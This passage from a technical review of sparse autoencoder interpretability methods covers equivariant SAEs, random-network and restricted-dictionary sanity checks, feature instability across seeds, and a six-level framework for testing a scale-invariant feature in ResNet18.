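One matrix M_g changes every direction and leaves the coefficients zᵢ fixed. Rotating an image of an arch by 90° leaves the coefficient for "arch" at 1 and changes its direction to that of an arch on its side. An ordinary SAE has no such rule, so it needs a separate latent for each orientation.

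The equivariant SAE has two parts. The first is trained to be invariant to the transformation. In the simplest of three versions, it receives the activations for any rotated copy of an image and reconstructs those of one chosen copy, by minimising ‖f(x) − SAE(f(gx))‖². The second part is a matrix M, fitted separately so that applying it p times to the activations approximates the effect of rotating the image p times. Reflections need a second matrix. Unlike in a group crosscoder, the number of parameters doesn't grow with the number of transformations.

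The artificial activations had 16 dimensions and 8, 16, 18 or 32 features. Each input contained one feature on average, and about a quarter of inputs contained two or more. A known matrix transformed the feature directions, and applying it 4, 8, 16 or 32 times returned them to where they started. Erdogan and Lucic compared their SAEs with group crosscoders, ordinary SAEs and archetypal SAEs, whose directions must be weighted averages of real activations.

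The equivariant SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately than the baselines, but as the number of features grew they came closer to the true directions and were better at detecting which features were present. Erdogan and Lucic suspect that the other SAEs learn directions that match no true feature but help to reconstruct several inputs.

The winning method still made many mistakes. In a variant that picked the reference copy of each feature at random, the average cosine between learned and true directions was about 0.8 with 32 features. Detection from the single best latent had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.61 to 0.68 with 8 features, but 0.29 to 0.45 with 32. A detector that always output "present" would score 0.06. The data also followed exactly the rule the method assumes, which a trained network may not follow.

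### Shapes, galaxies and blood cells

Nobody knows the true features of trained networks, so Erdogan and Lucic tested whether a classifier could predict known properties of an image from the SAE's output. Their first images had a simple shape in each quadrant. In all three networks they tried, a learned matrix explained more than 97% of the variance in the activations of rotated or reflected images. A baseline that assumed the activations did not change explained about 18% to 20% of the variance in a small convolutional network and 95% in a vision transformer.

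One set of equivariant SAEs had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.78 on whether a given shape appeared anywhere in a rotated image, compared with 0.72 for the best ordinary SAE. The gap was wider for questions about a shape's orientation, at 0.80 against 0.65. But restoring the original orientation requires applying M the right number of times, so the equivariant SAE apparently receives the rotation as extra information. The question about the shape alone is therefore the fairer comparison.

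The other two tests avoid this problem because their labels don't depend on orientation and the classifier used only the latents. Equivariant SAEs gave the best predictions for both 10,000 galaxy images in four classes and about 42,000 images of 18 blood cell types. For galaxies, their predictions were as good as those of a classifier that used the network's activations directly.

Better features again tended to come with worse reconstruction on the galaxies, the cells and the vision transformer, but not on the two small networks trained on shapes. Among the three versions tested on galaxies, the one with the most accurate reconstruction gave the worst predictions, so reconstruction error would have been a poor basis for choosing a dictionary.

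All of these symmetries were rotations and reflections, and the results may not carry over to changes in size. In the earlier example, three directions 120° apart stood for circles of increasing radius, and no matrix could represent the change in size. If the transformation had instead carried the third direction back to the first, turning the plane by 120° would have represented it exactly. The assumption behind the equivariant SAE can therefore hold for overlapping features that rotate but fail for those that change size. The reference copy is also a problem, because the activations for a shrunken image may lack the detail needed to reconstruct those for a larger one.

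### Networks and dictionaries that have learned nothing

The main negative controls come from language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each latent from text that activated it, then used the description to judge which words activated the latent. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones.

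The scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Much of the apparent structure must therefore have come from the text. A random network normally receives the same vector each time a word appears, so a latent can respond reliably to that word even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues found that latents in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks but stayed tied to one word or a few in random networks. Tests with a more definite right answer also distinguish trained networks from random ones. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which SAEs trained on a chess-playing network recovered much of the board, with a reconstruction score of 0.85, while SAEs trained on a random network scored 0.01.

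An untrained ResNet18 would be a natural control for scale. Random filters preserve some edges and textures, and a straight edge looks much the same after enlargement, so some latents might respond equally at two sizes even in an untrained network. If such latents were as common there as in the trained network, finding them would not be evidence of what ResNet18 had learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but restricted the dictionary. They first tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at once. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.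 When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while another type recovered 3 of the 3,200.

They then trained SAEs on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In some, they fixed the decoder or the encoder at random values. In others, they kept each decoder direction within about 37° of its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). In 2,304 dimensions, a direction restricted this way has practically no chance of reaching an arbitrary feature. The table compares the fully trained SAEs with whichever kind of restricted SAE did best on each measure.

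| Measure | Fully trained | Best restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. The fully trained SAEs still had a small overall advantage. In repeated runs, they were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on predicting concepts in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. Shi and colleagues report a counterexample in GPT-2 small, where a dictionary with a frozen random decoder was markedly worse at controlling a specific behaviour through a few latents.

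The evidence from vision is limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP, an image model, by examining the pictures that triggered rarely active latents. Some trained latents in two layers had clearer meanings, but many in two other layers were ambiguous.

### Different seeds, different features

SAEs trained on the same network can also learn different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of a single latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents in Pythia-160M and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on the smaller model, about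 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single run can miss interpretable features.

Earlier work had suggested that features were more stable across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to two seeds, although Shi and colleagues point out that one of its three training methods learned different features each time. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty learned more consistent features across seeds than TopK SAEs, and that larger dictionaries were less consistent.

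Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. Latents that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others have little effect individually, but together they occupy a small set of dimensions that does reappear. Suppose one run finds three directions along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

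(0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67).

No pair of latents has a cosine above 0.67, so none counts as shared, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Something similar could happen with circle size if it varies continuously, because each run could divide the range of sizes differently.

Dictionary size raises a further doubt. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning features that are unique, complete and indivisible. Adding missing latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduced the error by about 10%, so the smaller one was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. This second SAE explained 55% of the variance in those directions, using about four latents for each, which suggests that many of the original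 latents were combinations of smaller pieces. Shi and colleagues reply that neither test shows how these pieces relate to the network's own features.

The choice of dictionary directions could change the conclusion about scale. Suppose a layer writes every circle along a direction c and adds an orthogonal direction b when the circle is large. The layer then has a scale-invariant circle feature, c. A dictionary with the directions c and b needs both latents for a large circle, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with the directions c and c + b needs only one latent, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ if the penalty accounts for the length of the direction. The second dictionary has the lower penalty, but its first latent is inactive for large circles. A researcher would find one detector for small circles and another for large ones, and would report a scale-equivariant family.

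This error is called absorption, and it doesn't require superposition, because c and b don't overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a real case in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent for words beginning with S didn't activate on "short" because a latent for that word encoded its first letter instead. An SAE that separates mixed channels could therefore hide a scale-invariant feature in a new way.

### Six claims about a hidden feature

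Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of the claim that a network "has" a feature, from being able to read information in a layer to explaining the computation. A result at one level doesn't necessarily establish the levels below it. No published study appears to have applied these levels to scale. The tests in the table follow from the definitions and assume a block of ResNet18 that adds a small copy of a pattern at In to a large copy at Pre, both along a direction v.

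| Level | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Post carries information about the pattern at each size | Some readout beats guessing at every size |
| 2. Accessibility | One readout of a stated kind recovers the pattern at any size | Fit the readout at one size and test it at others |
| 3. Identification | v is the feature's direction | Find v again with new seeds and dictionary sizes |
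| 4. Functional substitution | The dictionary preserves what the classifier needs | Replace Post with its reconstruction and measure accuracy at each size |
| 5. Causal deployment | The classifier uses v | Ablate v and measure the effect at each size |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The block builds the feature by adding the two copies | Match the scaled weights and predict new results |

**Levels 1 and 2** require natural images of objects at several sizes. For a wheel feature, one could sort photographs by wheel width into bands of 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and 80 to 160 pixels. This avoids the soft edges of enlarged images, but large wheels tend to appear in close-ups with different backgrounds. Drawn wheels would provide a check, because their size can be changed while everything else stays the same.

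Testing at a new size matters because a readout can create the invariance. Even if the layer contains only a family of size-specific copies, a readout fitted to both sizes can lie halfway between two orthogonal copies and respond equally to each. A readout fitted only to the small copy would not respond to the large one.

The same readout should fail on other round objects and do worse on an untrained network. In the chess study, readouts from a random network scored 0.89 for castling rights, because castling rights correlate with the move number and the notation. Showing that the feature is hidden also requires fitting the best readout from each single channel and finding that none does nearly as well as the readout from all channels.

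Level 3 requires training several SAEs with different seeds and sizes, and comparing subspaces if individual directions don't match. A restricted dictionary shows how many candidates arise by chance. If 1% of 2,048 latents passed a test of equal response by chance, about 20 candidates would be false. To measure how often the SAE misses real features, one could plant a feature by adding a known direction to the real activations wherever a chosen pattern appears, at either size, then check whether the SAE recovers it. If the SAE missed most planted features of a given frequency, failing to find a natural one would be weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

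**Level 4** concerns the dictionary as a whole. Average accuracy could hide the loss of a feature that matters only for unusually small or large objects, so accuracy would need to be measured separately at each size. Good accuracy would still not show that the classifier uses v.

**Level 5** requires ablating a direction instead of a channel. If μ is the average of v · h, the ablated activation is

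h′ = h − (v · h − μ)v.

This fixes the component along v and leaves everything orthogonal to it unchanged. Removing v from In should weaken the response to the small pattern but not the large one, and removing it from Pre should do the reverse. In also feeds the convolutions that produce Pre, so the first test should change only the copy of In that goes directly to the sum. Random directions with the same variance would be a suitable control. The effect should then appear in the classification of small or large objects that contain the pattern.

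A latent whose direction closely matches a true feature may still fail to detect it. In Shi and colleagues' tests on artificial data, 22 latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with true features. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of them never activated when their feature was present, and in a degraded dictionary, up to 17 never did.

**Level 6** asks how the block produces the two copies. Longon's proposed check, whether the weights match after a change of scale, has to compare weights between directions when features are spread over many channels. If the block builds wheels from curves, with a curve direction a and a wheel direction v, the combined weight at each position p of the filter grid is

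K(p) = Σ_{c,c′} v_c W_{cc′}(p) a_{c′}.

The grids K for the small and large versions should match after scaling. Superposition makes this test less reliable, because every feature whose direction overlaps with a or v also contributes to K. Shi and colleagues report a toy model in which the resulting false connections were as strong as some real ones, so no threshold could separate the two.

The account should therefore also predict results that nobody used to construct it. One could use the responses of In and Pre to a wheel of intermediate size to predict whether their sum holds steady or dips, then measure Post to check. One could also remove the large-curve directions from the input to the convolutions. If the account is right, the block should stop responding to large wheels but still respond to small ones.
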